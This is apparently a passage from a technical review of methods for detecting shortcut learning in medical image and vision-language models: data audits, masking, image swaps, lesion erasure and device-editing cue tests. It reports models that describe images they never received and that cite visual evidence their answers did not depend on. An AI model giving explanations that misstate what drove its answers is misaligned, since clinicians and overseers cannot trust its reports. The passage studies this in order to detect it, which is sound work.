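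Skin colour is moderately detectable but has no utility, so a model would gain nothing by using it alone. Age has some utility but is hard to read from the images, and for skin cancer it is partly legitimate evidence. The scores measure how easily a model could exploit an attribute, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether the model should use it.

ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a skin cancer dataset drawn from two clinics, one that mainly treated high-risk patients and one that was a general practice. The clinics used different cameras, and one clinic often put a ruler in the picture to track a lesion's growth. A model could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer. Pavlak and colleagues audited HAM10000, a collection of skin images from two sites, and were more concerned about the source of the image than about skin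 colour, rulers or ink.

A utility of 0.052 doesn't tell a developer how much a model's performance might suffer. G-AUDIT therefore includes an optional calibration:

1. Add an easily visible mark to the images, initially only to those with a positive label.
2. Weaken the association by switching the mark on or off in some of the images, until the utility has the desired value.
3. Train a diagnostic model on the marked images.
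4. Test it on images where the mark has the same association with the label as in training.
5. Test it again with the association fully reversed, so that every negative image has the mark and no positive one does.

At the utilities of the top three attributes, the AUC was about 0.2 lower in the second test than in the first. This drop is a worst-case estimate, not a forecast for a model trained on ISIC. The added mark is perfectly detectable, unlike the year of collection, and few real clinics would have the association exactly reversed. Still, the result shows that a model can come to depend heavily on a cue with a utility of only about 0.05.

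Pavlak and colleagues used artificial cues to check whether the two scores predict harm. They tried 36 combinations of cue and strength of association, and the method identified 32 as detectable. The four it missed all involved mild image compression, which had almost no effect on the diagnostic models. Among cues of equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger drops in AUC.

G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. One dataset contained short passages from medical records, and the task was to recognise language that stigmatises patients, such as "claims" when it casts doubt on what a patient said. For two of the three kinds of stigmatising language, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that recognised the specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of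 the paediatric patients were Black.

In records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, with death as the label, some of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as temperature. A missing measurement can be informative because staff decide what to measure partly by how ill the patient looks. The estimated worst-case loss again reached 0.2 AUC for some attributes. Drenkow and colleagues also compared each attribute's detectability with how easily they could recover it from the internal state of a trained mortality model. The rank correlations were between 0.75 and 0.92, depending on the type of network or program used to estimate detectability. An audit before training can therefore give a fair idea of what a model will encode, at least for tabular data.

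### Masking the diseased region

Unlike both scores, the partial-input test doesn't require anyone to have recorded the attribute. For images, it involves hiding the part that shows the disease and training a network on the rest.

Early in the pandemic, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) audited four collections of chest X-rays, only one of which contained COVID-19 patients, in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*. They covered the centre of each image with a black square that hid most of the lungs. A network trained to identify which collection an image came from could still distinguish any two collections with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.999. Early detectors whose positive images all came from the COVID-19 collection could therefore have scored very well without using the lungs.

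In another experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, again with the lungs hidden. They left one of the other collections out of training and used it for the negative test images. The AUC fell to 0.68, 0.62 or 0.36, depending on which collection they left out. The lowest figure came from a collection of children's X-rays, which looked so unlike the negatives in training that the network gave them higher COVID-19 scores than the real cases. Leaving out a collection made the test fairer, but differences between sources still distorted it.

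Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, applied the same idea to PadChest, a large Spanish collection. Networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia when a black box covered the lungs. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60 respectively. These three facts could explain part of the masked result, but the networks evidently used other information as well.

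Some of that may have been real evidence of disease. Fluid from an effusion can be visible outside the area marked as lung, and an enlarged heart lies partly outside it. A mask that follows the lungs exactly also leaves their outline visible, so the researchers also tried a rectangular box. A high score on masked images is a false alarm if the mask leaves signs of the disease visible.

The result was more reassuring for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. In a collection of 1,345 photographs, the AUC was 0.68 for full images and 0.44 when a box covered the disc. The rest of the photograph apparently contained no strong shortcut, although a network might have learned a weaker one from a larger collection.

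Masking also cannot reveal shortcuts inside the region it hides, so Maguolo and Nanni describe their results as the minimum ability of a network to recognise the source. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) instead blacked out everything except the heart and lungs. Their best network identified which of four large collections an X-ray came from with an F1 score of 99%, and it reached 89% when it saw only thin white outlines of the organs. The outlines may reflect differences in the patients' ages, builds or posture. Cropping out markers and text therefore doesn't stop a network from identifying the source.

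### Searching for groups with high error

Another approach, *subgroup discovery*, looks for groups of similar examples on which a trained model does unusually badly, without being told what the examples have in common. It needs a model and labelled test data, so it isn't purely a data audit, but it can suggest attributes that nobody recorded.

The version in *Slicing Through Bias* has four steps:

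1. Take the numbers by which the classifier represents each film just before its final decision.
2. Condense them to 128 numbers while keeping what matters for the prediction.
3. Sort the films into clusters, separately for patients with and without the disease.
4. Rank the clusters by the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the correct answer, then compare the best with the worst.

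For atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, the researchers looked through the clusters and noticed heart monitor cables. They checked 100 films from each of the best and worst clusters. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the films in the worst cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, cables appeared in 50% of the films in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. This is what one would expect if cables made the model more likely to report atelectasis, though the films with cables could differ in other ways.

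The same study found that a model's AUC for pneumothorax differed between men and women, who also differed in how often they had chest drains. When the researchers balanced the drains across the sexes, the AUC difference was no longer statistically significant. An auditor who looked only at sex would have found the unequal performance but not its likely cause.

The clusters don't come with names, and people can only recognise cues they can see. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, tried to automate the naming by comparing the radiologists' reports for misclassified and correctly classified films. They trained pneumothorax classifiers on data in which tubes and other devices were correlated with the *absence* of disease, then searched for the resulting errors. Words such as "tube" and "line" consistently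 stood out in the reports. The groups were much less clear, with only 54% to 64% of each group's top ten films belonging to the affected patients, against 47% for a baseline without grouping. These figures overstate the method's performance because they come from whichever of up to five groups best matched the planted cue.

### What an audit can miss

Drenkow and colleagues suggest that G-AUDIT would have automatically found the watermarks and chest drains that earlier researchers had to search for by hand. But it could do so only in datasets with a column for each, and the original NIH labels had no column for drains.

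Recorded attributes sometimes reveal an unrecorded one, as the image dimensions did for the camera. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train networks on a small set of fully documented images, then use them to predict attributes such as age or image quality for the rest. This helps when a known attribute is missing from most records, but it can't supply one that nobody has thought to record.

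Several weak cues can also combine into a strong one. Data AUDIT considers attributes "in isolation", and G-AUDIT also scores them one by one. Suppose half of the patients have a disease and a dataset contains 21 cues, each of which points to the right diagnosis 60% of the time, independently of the others. Each has a mutual information of only 0.029 bits, so an auditor might dismiss them all, but a model that followed the majority of the cues would be right 83% of the time. An auditor can test for this by training a simple model on all the recorded attributes together, as Sourget and colleagues did with birth year, sex and view.

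Outside auditors often can't obtain the training data. Drenkow and colleagues could not share the clinical notes they audited because the notes identify patients. A hospital that buys a vision-language model usually has even less access. It can audit its own films, but the model may have learned a shortcut from data the hospital will never see.

A model might not use a shortcut that is available. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) examined a set of multiple-choice questions used to train reasoning models. The right options are passages from real documents and the wrong ones were written by a language model, so a model could learn to recognise human writing instead of solving the problem. A classifier that used only surface statistics, such as word length and the frequency of rare words, separated right from wrong options with an AUC of 0.562.

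Xin trained one small language model on the original questions and another on paraphrases that removed most of the difference in style. Both models then answered paraphrased questions, with and without one wrong option restored to its original wording. Restoring the option reduced accuracy by 2.1 percentage points for the model trained on the original questions and by 2.7 points for the other, so training on the original data had not made the model more dependent on style. Xin concludes that a model does not necessarily exploit a shortcut that can be detected in its data.

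The principle is right, but this experiment is weak support for it. Xin trained each model once, for only 60 steps, and the models scored 28% and 30% on ordinary test questions, where guessing would give 25%. Models that had learned so little of the task may not have had time to learn the shortcut either.

### Why audit before testing the model

Despite these gaps, an audit takes little computation. Measuring utility requires only a table of labels and attributes, and measuring detectability requires a few small networks. Drenkow and colleagues point out that G-AUDIT runs once for each dataset and task, whereas a model audit must be repeated for every new model. Much of the work can be reused for a new task on the same data.

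Auditors can also check the data before anyone trains the diagnostic model, when collecting more films of untreated pneumothorax may be enough to fix the problem. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), which audits a collection of fake news, similarly argues that when its tests, which need few resources, succeed, the problem lies with the benchmark, whatever model someone later runs on it.

An audit also gives the auditor a cue to look for in the model's stated reasoning, and a reason to revise the estimate of what silence means. That estimate assumed that the model was as likely to have used the drain as not. If the auditor instead starts with a probability π, and the model discloses a cue it has used with probability *d*, the chance that it used the drain without citing it becomes

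π(1 − *d*) / (1 − π*d*)

With a disclosure rate of 25% and a prior probability π of 50% that the model uses the drain, there was a 43% chance that it used the drain when its reasoning didn't mention it. If an audit shows that drains are common, visible and strongly associated with the label, the auditor might raise π to 80%, which raises that chance to 75%. If drains are equally common in patients with and without pneumothorax, π might be 10%, and the chance falls to 8%. These values of π are guesses, since nobody has established how often models use the shortcuts that audits find. To measure π instead, a tester has to change the drain or the pleural line and see whether the model's answer changes.

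## Does the answer depend on the evidence it cites?

In an *evidence test*, the tester removes or changes the legitimate evidence, keeps the rest of the input fixed, and checks whether the answer changes. The tester doesn't have to suspect any particular shortcut. In the opening case's evidence test, the model still reported a pneumothorax after the pleural line was removed from the film, so its answer did not need the line that its report cited.

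It is difficult to change the cited evidence while keeping the rest of the input fixed. Testers have withheld the whole image, swapped it for another patient's, covered the diseased region, and erased only the lesion. A test shows more clearly whether the model used the evidence when it changes little else.

### Taking the image away

The crudest evidence test asks the question without the image, much as the partial-input test withholds the premise. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images they never supplied, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and gave them to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models of the time. On average, the models described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time, without expressing doubt. When the prompt included the kind of instructions evaluators often add, most models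 did so 90% to 100% of the time.

Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages. The medical ones tended toward serious disease. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from an image they hadn't provided, it often diagnosed a heart attack, melanoma or another cancer.

The group also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, though guessing would account for part of that. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 got 65.5% right with the images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. After subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores, it kept 52.5%, which is still a lot for questions that are supposed to require an image.

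In one experiment, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters was trained on ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with every image removed. On held-out questions, it outscored all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-ray, and some were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. The X-ray findings cited in those explanations cannot have determined the answers, because the model cannot receive images.

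This shows that a model can give a correct answer and a plausible visual explanation without any visual evidence. It doesn't show that a model ignores an image it is given, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that it does. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the same answer with and without the image as only a proxy for not using the image. They also suspect that a model without the image answers either from regularities in the wording or from an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist.

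The result of a no-image test also depends on the prompt and on what a model answers by default. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tested. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, models without the images scored close to chance. MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen", which made it very accurate on normal scans and very inaccurate on abnormal ones. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues replaced chest X-rays with a photograph of a cat. Three models that normally responded to the X-ray now either declined to answer or said "no" to every question about a finding. Their accuracy on the questions they answered was therefore the share whose correct answer was "no".

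Mirages were still common in mid-2026. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found them in 57.3% to 75.0% of responses from 14 models. Report generators can behave similarly. In *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026), a system called RGRG selected ten regions to write about from an entirely black image, compared with an average of 12.8 for real X-rays.

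Developers can train this behaviour away without solving the underlying problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that eliminated mirages on blank images. The remaining mirages occurred when the model received the wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. A model can therefore pass the no-image test by recognising that an image is missing, yet fail to use the images it receives.

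### Swapping in another patient's image

Swapping the image avoids this weakness because the model still receives a medical image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks, replacing each image with a random one from the same benchmark. In 38% to 43% of all responses, the model had made a claim about what the original image showed, yet gave the same answer after the swap.

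One question was whether the liver in an abdominal CT scan was normal. Given a chest X-ray instead, one version of the model wrote that such an X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but still described the liver as normal in size and shape.

The 38% to 43% figure probably overstates the problem. Each question had only one replacement image, and a random replacement often supports the same answer. For example, if both scans show a normal liver, a careful reader will give the same answer for both when asked whether the liver is normal.

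Lotfinia and colleagues controlled for this by choosing the replacements according to their labels. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight open-weight systems. Five were vision-language models. Two were language models that received only the question, and one was an image classifier, built on a network called RAD-DINO, that received only the X-ray. For each of the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, the researchers swapped in one film with the same label for that finding and one with the opposite label. They then calculated two rates from the answers that had been correct on the original film:

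- The *unrelated-image answer rate* (UAR) is the percentage that stay the same when the new film has the same label.
- The *opposite-label flip rate* (OFR) is the percentage that change when the new film has the opposite label.

A high OFR isn't sufficient evidence of image use, since a model might change its answer whenever the picture changes. The *swap specificity premium* (SSP) therefore subtracts the changes that occur when the label stays the same:

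SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR)

Gemma-4-26B changed 53.6% of its correct answers when the label changed and 22.3% (100 − 77.7) when the label stayed the same. The difference is 31.3 percentage points, but the published value is 30.9 because the model declined to answer some questions and the three figures cover slightly different cases.

| System | Accuracy on all its questions (%) | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
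| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (question only) | 55.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (question only) | 40.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier (X-ray only) | 72.2 | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

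LLaVA-Med received every X-ray and answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed its answers about equally often whether or not the label changed. MedGemma-27B-text received no X-rays but was more accurate than both. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always answers "yes".

Lotfinia and colleagues emphasise that replacing an X-ray with one that has the opposite label leaves roughly half of the correct answers unchanged, even in systems that respond to the X-ray. An unchanged answer doesn't show that a system ignored the image, since the RAD-DINO classifier, whose only input is the image, kept 40.5% of its correct answers. A system can also keep its answer because it misreads the new film, or because the film's label, which a program extracted from the written report, is wrong. The SSP equals the sensitivity plus the specificity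 on the replacement films, minus 100, so it measures skill and image use together. A reader who looked at every film and was right about 65% of the time on both positive and negative ones would get the same SSP as Gemma, 30.9.

A high premium doesn't rule out a shortcut either. The opposite-label film comes from a different patient, so the devices, the other findings and the look of the film can all change along with the diagnosis. Among the invented patients in the first section, 70% of those with a pneumothorax have a drain, as do 5% of the others. A program that checks only for drains would have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, which gives a premium of 65, more than twice Gemma's. A swap can therefore show that an answer depends on the image, but not that it depends on the cited evidence.

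### Covering the finding

A test of whether an answer depends on the cited evidence must change only that evidence. Lotfinia and colleagues used 452 cases, some of which share a film, in which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. They covered each box with a black rectangle, which changed 29.8% of Gemma's correct answers, 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's and 17.5% of Qwen's.

A black rectangle might change some answers wherever it is, so the researchers added a control edit, a rectangle of the same size elsewhere on the film. The control changed 3.0% of Gemma's correct answers when it was in a far corner and 9.6% when it was in a comparable part of the body, usually the mirror image of the marked region on the other side of the chest. The corner control would have made Gemma seem more dependent on the marked region than it was. A good control edit should disturb the image as much as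 the test edit does, apart from removing the evidence.

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports a much clearer result on everyday images. Masking the regions the model attended to lowered its accuracy by 47.3 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for masking the same number of random regions.

The weaker effect on X-rays may come partly from the boxes. When two radiologists rated 120 of them, one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other only 47. Two radiologists also read 100 of the X-ray cases with the box covered, and changed 38.4% and 13.3% of the answers they had given correctly on the original films. They had been told to judge from the rest of the image if the box hid what they needed, and evidently the rest was often enough. An unchanged answer on a covered film is therefore not necessarily a failure. The RAD-DINO classifier, which has no information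 except the image, changed only 6.3% of its correct answers.

Confidence did not indicate which answers depended on the marked region. Gemma's average confidence was 97.9% for correct answers that changed when the region was covered and 99.7% for those that didn't.

### Erasing the lesion

A black rectangle also looks like nothing a model would see in practice. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used inpainting instead, in which a program fills a hole in an image with content that fits its surroundings. They worked with colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. The procedure was as follows:

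1. Take an image on which an expert has outlined a lesion, such as a polyp.
2. Remove the outlined area and a margin of five pixels, and fill the hole by inpainting. This is the erased image.
3. Return to the original and use the same program to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere, leaving the lesion intact. This is the control edit.
4. Ask the same yes-or-no question about each version.

The *evidence sensitivity gap* (ESG) compares how often a model denies the lesion in the two edited versions. Denying it means answering "absent" or declining to decide:

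ESG = P(denied | erased) − P(denied | control edit)

The control edit separates three kinds of model that would otherwise be easy to confuse:

| What the answer depends on | Original | Erased | Control edit | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lesion | Present | Absent | Present | 1 |
| The question or the surroundings | Present | Present | Present | 0 |
| Any trace of editing | Present | Absent | Absent | 0 |

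Nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered correctly on 82.9% to 88.8% of the images that contained a lesion. After the lesion was erased, they still reported it on 41.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 61.6% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 219 images. Their gaps ranged from 0.269 to 0.470. Accuracy concealed most of the difference between the models, which varied by less than 6 percentage points in accuracy but by about 20 in how often they reported erased lesions.

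Gurram and colleagues also replaced the image with uniform grey for 183 of the lesion cases. None of the nine models reported a lesion, and all asked for a better image. This differs from the mirages of early 2026, perhaps because the prompt explicitly allowed such a request and the questions contained no clinical history. All nine models would have passed a no-image test, even though many of their answers did not depend on the lesion.

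The wording of the question explains only part of the result. Some questions asked whether there was any abnormality, and "yes" could be correct on an erased image if the patient had another abnormality. When the question named the finding, the models still reported it on 37.7% to 53.5% of the erased images. Three of the models were also tested with cautionary prompts, worked examples, more reasoning or higher image resolution, and they still reported erased lesions at similar rates.

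### Whether the lesion was really gone

A model that reports a polyp after the edit may be right if part of the polyp remains. Gurram and colleagues therefore had a radiologist and a gastroenterologist read 36 of the erased images, mixed with others, without knowing which was which. The specialists still saw the finding in 16 of them. The commercial models reported it 64.6% of the time on those 16 images and 43.3% of the time on the other 20 (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%).

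Incomplete erasure therefore inflates the main result but doesn't account for all of it. The size of the remaining effect is uncertain because only one specialist read each type of image and only 20 erasures passed. In an earlier round, two trainee physicians each saw no sign of the finding in the same ten erased images. The models reported the finding on 26% of those images, and the lower bound of the confidence interval was 10%.

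Some diseases also leave signs outside the outlined area. A brain tumour pushes the surrounding tissue aside, and a breast mass casts a shadow on ultrasound. A radiologist recognises pneumothorax by the pleural line and the absence of lung markings beyond it, so filling in the outlined area may not make the lung look normal. A tester who erases only the pleural line, as in the opening case, should have a radiologist confirm that the edited film no longer supports the diagnosis.

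### Edited images and real ones

Inpainting leaves traces even when a person can't see them. Gurram and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish control-edited images from untouched ones, and it achieved an AUC of 0.826. Realism also varies from image to image. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), radiologists gave mammograms with the lesions painted out ratings broadly similar to those of real healthy mammograms, although the edits had introduced some visible differences.

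These traces matter most when developers train a model on edited images, because the model can learn them as a shortcut. Gurram and colleagues trained one model on images with erased lesions but no control edits. When they made control edits with an unfamiliar tool, the model wrongly reported 43.2% of the still fully visible lesions as absent. It had partly learned to associate editing with the absence of a lesion. Adding control edits to the training reduced the figure to 16.0%.

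The researchers trained their main model, MedScope-4B, on erased, control-edited and untouched images together. It reported the lesion as absent in 90.4% of the erased images and 14.6% of the control edits, so its ESG was 0.758, far above the commercial models'. At an earlier stage of the same training, the model reported 86.7% of the lesions in one set as absent after complete erasure, 19.6% when half of the lesion remained, and 7.0% when the researchers pasted the lesion back into the erased image. Its answers evidently depended mainly on the lesion rather than on traces of the edit.

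The advantage disappeared on unedited images. Gurram and colleagues took 103 pairs of frames from colonoscopy videos, one with a polyp and one without, and calculated the same kind of gap. MedScope-4B scored 0.243, no better than the model they had trained it from. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.466 and Claude Opus 5.5 0.447. Adding unedited images to the training raised MedScope-4B's score to 0.534 on these pairs, and to 0.612 at a hospital that had supplied no training data.

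Two frames of the same video may also differ in camera angle, lighting or instruments, so an unedited pair is less controlled than an edited one. But a model in a clinic will see only unedited images. A tester with both kinds of pair can check whether a result depends on the editing.

Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, also got mixed results from training against a counterfactual test. They rewarded a model for changing its answer when a similar-looking image with a different correct answer replaced the original. Its accuracy rose by 6.7 percentage points. But when the researchers cut the images into patches and scrambled them, the model kept its answer 70% of the time, compared with 52% before training.

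A low rate of reporting erased lesions can also be misleading. On 100 films from patients with a pneumothorax, MedScope-4B answered "absent" every time, so it reported no erased pneumothoraces, but its ESG was zero. Interpreting the rate also requires the model's accuracy on images where the lesion is present.

### From yes-or-no questions to written reports

Both the swaps and the erasures relied on yes-or-no questions, which make a changed answer easy to recognise, but radiologists are more likely to use these models to write reports. When Gurram and colleagues tried an open-ended request on 36 cases, the gaps for three commercial models were between 0.306 and 0.361, within the range from their yes-or-no questions. The sample is small, but the result gives no reason to think that the question format causes the weak dependence on the lesion.

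A full report contains many claims, and each may depend on a different part of the image. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, developed a method called CLEAR that tests them one at a time:

1. Divide the report into short clinical phrases.
2. Use a second model to find the region of the image to which each phrase refers.
3. Disturb that region and have the original model write the report again.
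4. Check whether the phrase survives, and whether a separate measure of how well the phrase fits the image has fallen.

If a model still writes "a pleural line at the right apex" when the right apex is hidden, it probably didn't need to see the line to write the phrase. This reasoning fails for some true statements. No single region contains the evidence for a correct statement that there is no consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). A model may also still correctly report changes spread across both lungs when one region is hidden. CLEAR therefore combines several signals to estimate the risk that a phrase lacks support in the image. On one large collection of chest X-rays, it scored 90.2% on a precision-recall measure, compared with 85.1% for the best earlier method.

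Zou and colleagues designed the method to find unsupported statements, so it cannot show whether a supported statement determined the diagnosis. In the opening case, removing the pleural line might remove the phrase about it from the report without changing the diagnosis. To test whether the diagnosis depends on the line, a tester has to compare the diagnoses with and without it, as well as the phrases.

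### What took the evidence's place

If erasing the evidence does not change the diagnosis, the model did not need that evidence on that film. It may still use it on other films. For example, a model that accepts either the line or the drain relies on the line when there is no drain.

If the shortcut is unknown, the tester can't pick out films that lack it, and the evidence test does not identify it. Gurram and colleagues could not determine whether their commercial models were responding to the organ, an instrument, the tissue around the lesion or what was left of the lesion itself. On a film with a drain, the cue could also be the look of a portable scan or the patient's posture. To find out which cue is maintaining the diagnosis, the tester has to change the suspected cue and leave the pleural line unchanged.

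## Does the answer change when only the shortcut changes?

A *cue test* changes only the suspected shortcut and keeps the legitimate evidence fixed. If the answers then change in a consistent direction, the shortcut caused the change. If the explanations given with the changed answers don't cite the shortcut, it is an unstated influence.

DeGrave and colleagues ran a cue test when they swapped laterality markers between films, and so did the group that compared photographs of the same moles with and without ink. The direction of the edit matters. Take the three models that would write the same report on a film showing both a pleural line and a drain:

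| Edit | Relies on the line | Relies on the drain | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the drain, leave the line | No change | Stops reporting pneumothorax | No change |
| Add a drain to a healthy lung | No change | Starts reporting pneumothorax | Starts reporting pneumothorax |

Removing drains exposes only the model that relies on them alone. Adding drains to healthy films also exposes the model that accepts either cue.

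### Removing a device from an X-ray

A marker in the corner is easy to cut out, but a pacemaker or a chest drain lies across the anatomy. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, remove such devices with a *diffusion model*, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise a little at a time. A second network, trained to recognise the device, steers the process. Neither is the diagnostic model under test. To remove a pacemaker, the method works as follows:

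1. Add noise to the real film, but stop while much of the original image remains.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate what the film would look like without the noise.
3. Adjust the film so that the second network is less likely to see a pacemaker, with a penalty for departing from the original.
4. Compare the estimate with the original, mark the pixels that differ most, and restore all the others.
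5. Remove a little noise and repeat from step 2 until none is left.

The fourth step keeps the rest of the film intact. If *M* is 1 for the marked pixels and 0 elsewhere, the corrected estimate is

*M* × estimate + (1 − *M*) × original

The method uses the comparison to mark the region, so nobody has to outline the pacemaker by hand. It starts marking pixels only halfway through because the early estimates are blurred. It is also fast enough for testing whole datasets, taking 14 seconds for five small images compared with 219 seconds for an earlier method.

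To check that the test responds to shortcut learning, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers that should differ in how much they used the cue. For each task, they trained one classifier on each of three sets of images. In the first set, the device appeared in every image with the disease and in no others. In the second, it appeared in 75% of images with the disease and 25% of those without. In the third, it appeared in 50% of both groups, so it predicted nothing. They then took a balanced set of test images, removed the device where it was present and added it where it was absent, and measured how far each classifier's score, between 0 and 1, moved on average.

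| Task and cue | Diseased training images with the cue | AUC, test images like the training set | AUC, balanced test images | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
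| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

The more strongly the cue predicted the disease in training, the more the score moved. But the pacemaker model trained on balanced data also had its scores move by 0.12, even though pacemakers didn't predict the disease in that data. That figure ignores direction, so it includes any disturbance from the edit. Signed averages separate this disturbance from reliance on the pacemaker. In the model with the most biased training, removing a pacemaker lowered the score by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. In the balanced model, both averages were within 0.02 of zero. An auditor who reported only the unsigned 0.12 could mistake the side effects of editing for reliance on the pacemaker.

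For the classifier trained on the most biased data, adding a drain raised the pneumothorax score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Perhaps the classifier responds to either a drain or a visible lung collapse, so the collapse keeps the score high after the drain is removed. Or the edits may have left enough of the tube for the classifier to recognise. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a test that only removed drains would have missed most of the effect.

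### When the cue cannot be removed cleanly

A diffusion model learns from real X-rays, in which drains accompany collapsed lungs, so when it removes a drain it may also make the lung look healthier. The diagnosis would then change for a legitimate reason, and the tester would wrongly attribute the change to the drain. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and take two precautions to reduce it. They train the device-recognising network only on images of diseased patients, so that it can't use the disease as a sign of the device, and they limit how much of the image can change. Neither precaution helps much where the drain lies over the pleural line, because the marked region then contains both.

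The edit can also remove too little, because the steering stops once the second network no longer detects the device, even if a person still could. A diagnostic model that then keeps its answer may be responding to what is left of the tube. Weng and colleagues measured the realism of their medical images with an automatic score that compares the edited set with real images. Their method scored better than its predecessor (64 against 94 on the NIH films, where lower is better), but the score doesn't measure whether a particular film still shows a drain or has lost its pleural line. A radiologist who reads the edited films without being told they were edited can check both.

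Adding the drain to a healthy film avoids part of the difficulty, since there are no signs of disease to erase. If the model then reports a pneumothorax, the tester only has to confirm that the edit didn't also add signs of a collapsed lung. But Weng and colleagues designed their method for cues confined to a small area, and some cues, such as the look of a portable scan, affect every pixel. For cues that affect the whole image, matching patients, as Badgeley and colleagues did for hip fractures, may be safer than editing.

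*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an edit can change besides its target. The tool adds a disease to a real chest X-ray from a written prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". It combines RoentGen, a diffusion model that generates chest X-rays from text, with a public method for editing existing images, and needs no further training. The suspected shortcut is another disease, so adding a lung mass to a normal X-ray should not change a model's score for a hernia.

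A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 edited films without seeing the prompts. They judged 745 of the 800 realistic. For six of the eight diseases, they found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of the films. The rates for emphysema and lung nodules were 76% and 70%, and Cooke and colleagues dropped both from the later tests. The readers saw no unedited films, so nobody knows how many of those they would have called unrealistic.

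Cooke and colleagues then ran four existing models on normal films and on six edited versions of each. All four changed their scores for diseases that the researchers had not asked the editing tool to add. In Ark+, the model least affected, an added lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. In ElixrB, the scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points.

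Not all of this is shortcut learning. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the films that were meant to gain only fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the films for each of the other diseases. A model that reports an enlarged heart on such a film may be right. Cooke and colleagues also warn of changes too subtle for a reader to see. A stricter version of the test would use only films in which readers saw the requested disease and no other.

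Training on the edited films reduced the unwanted changes and raised AUC for most diseases. But because each edited film had gained only one disease, the model also began to underestimate a second disease when it detected a first.

### Checking the explanation as well as the answer

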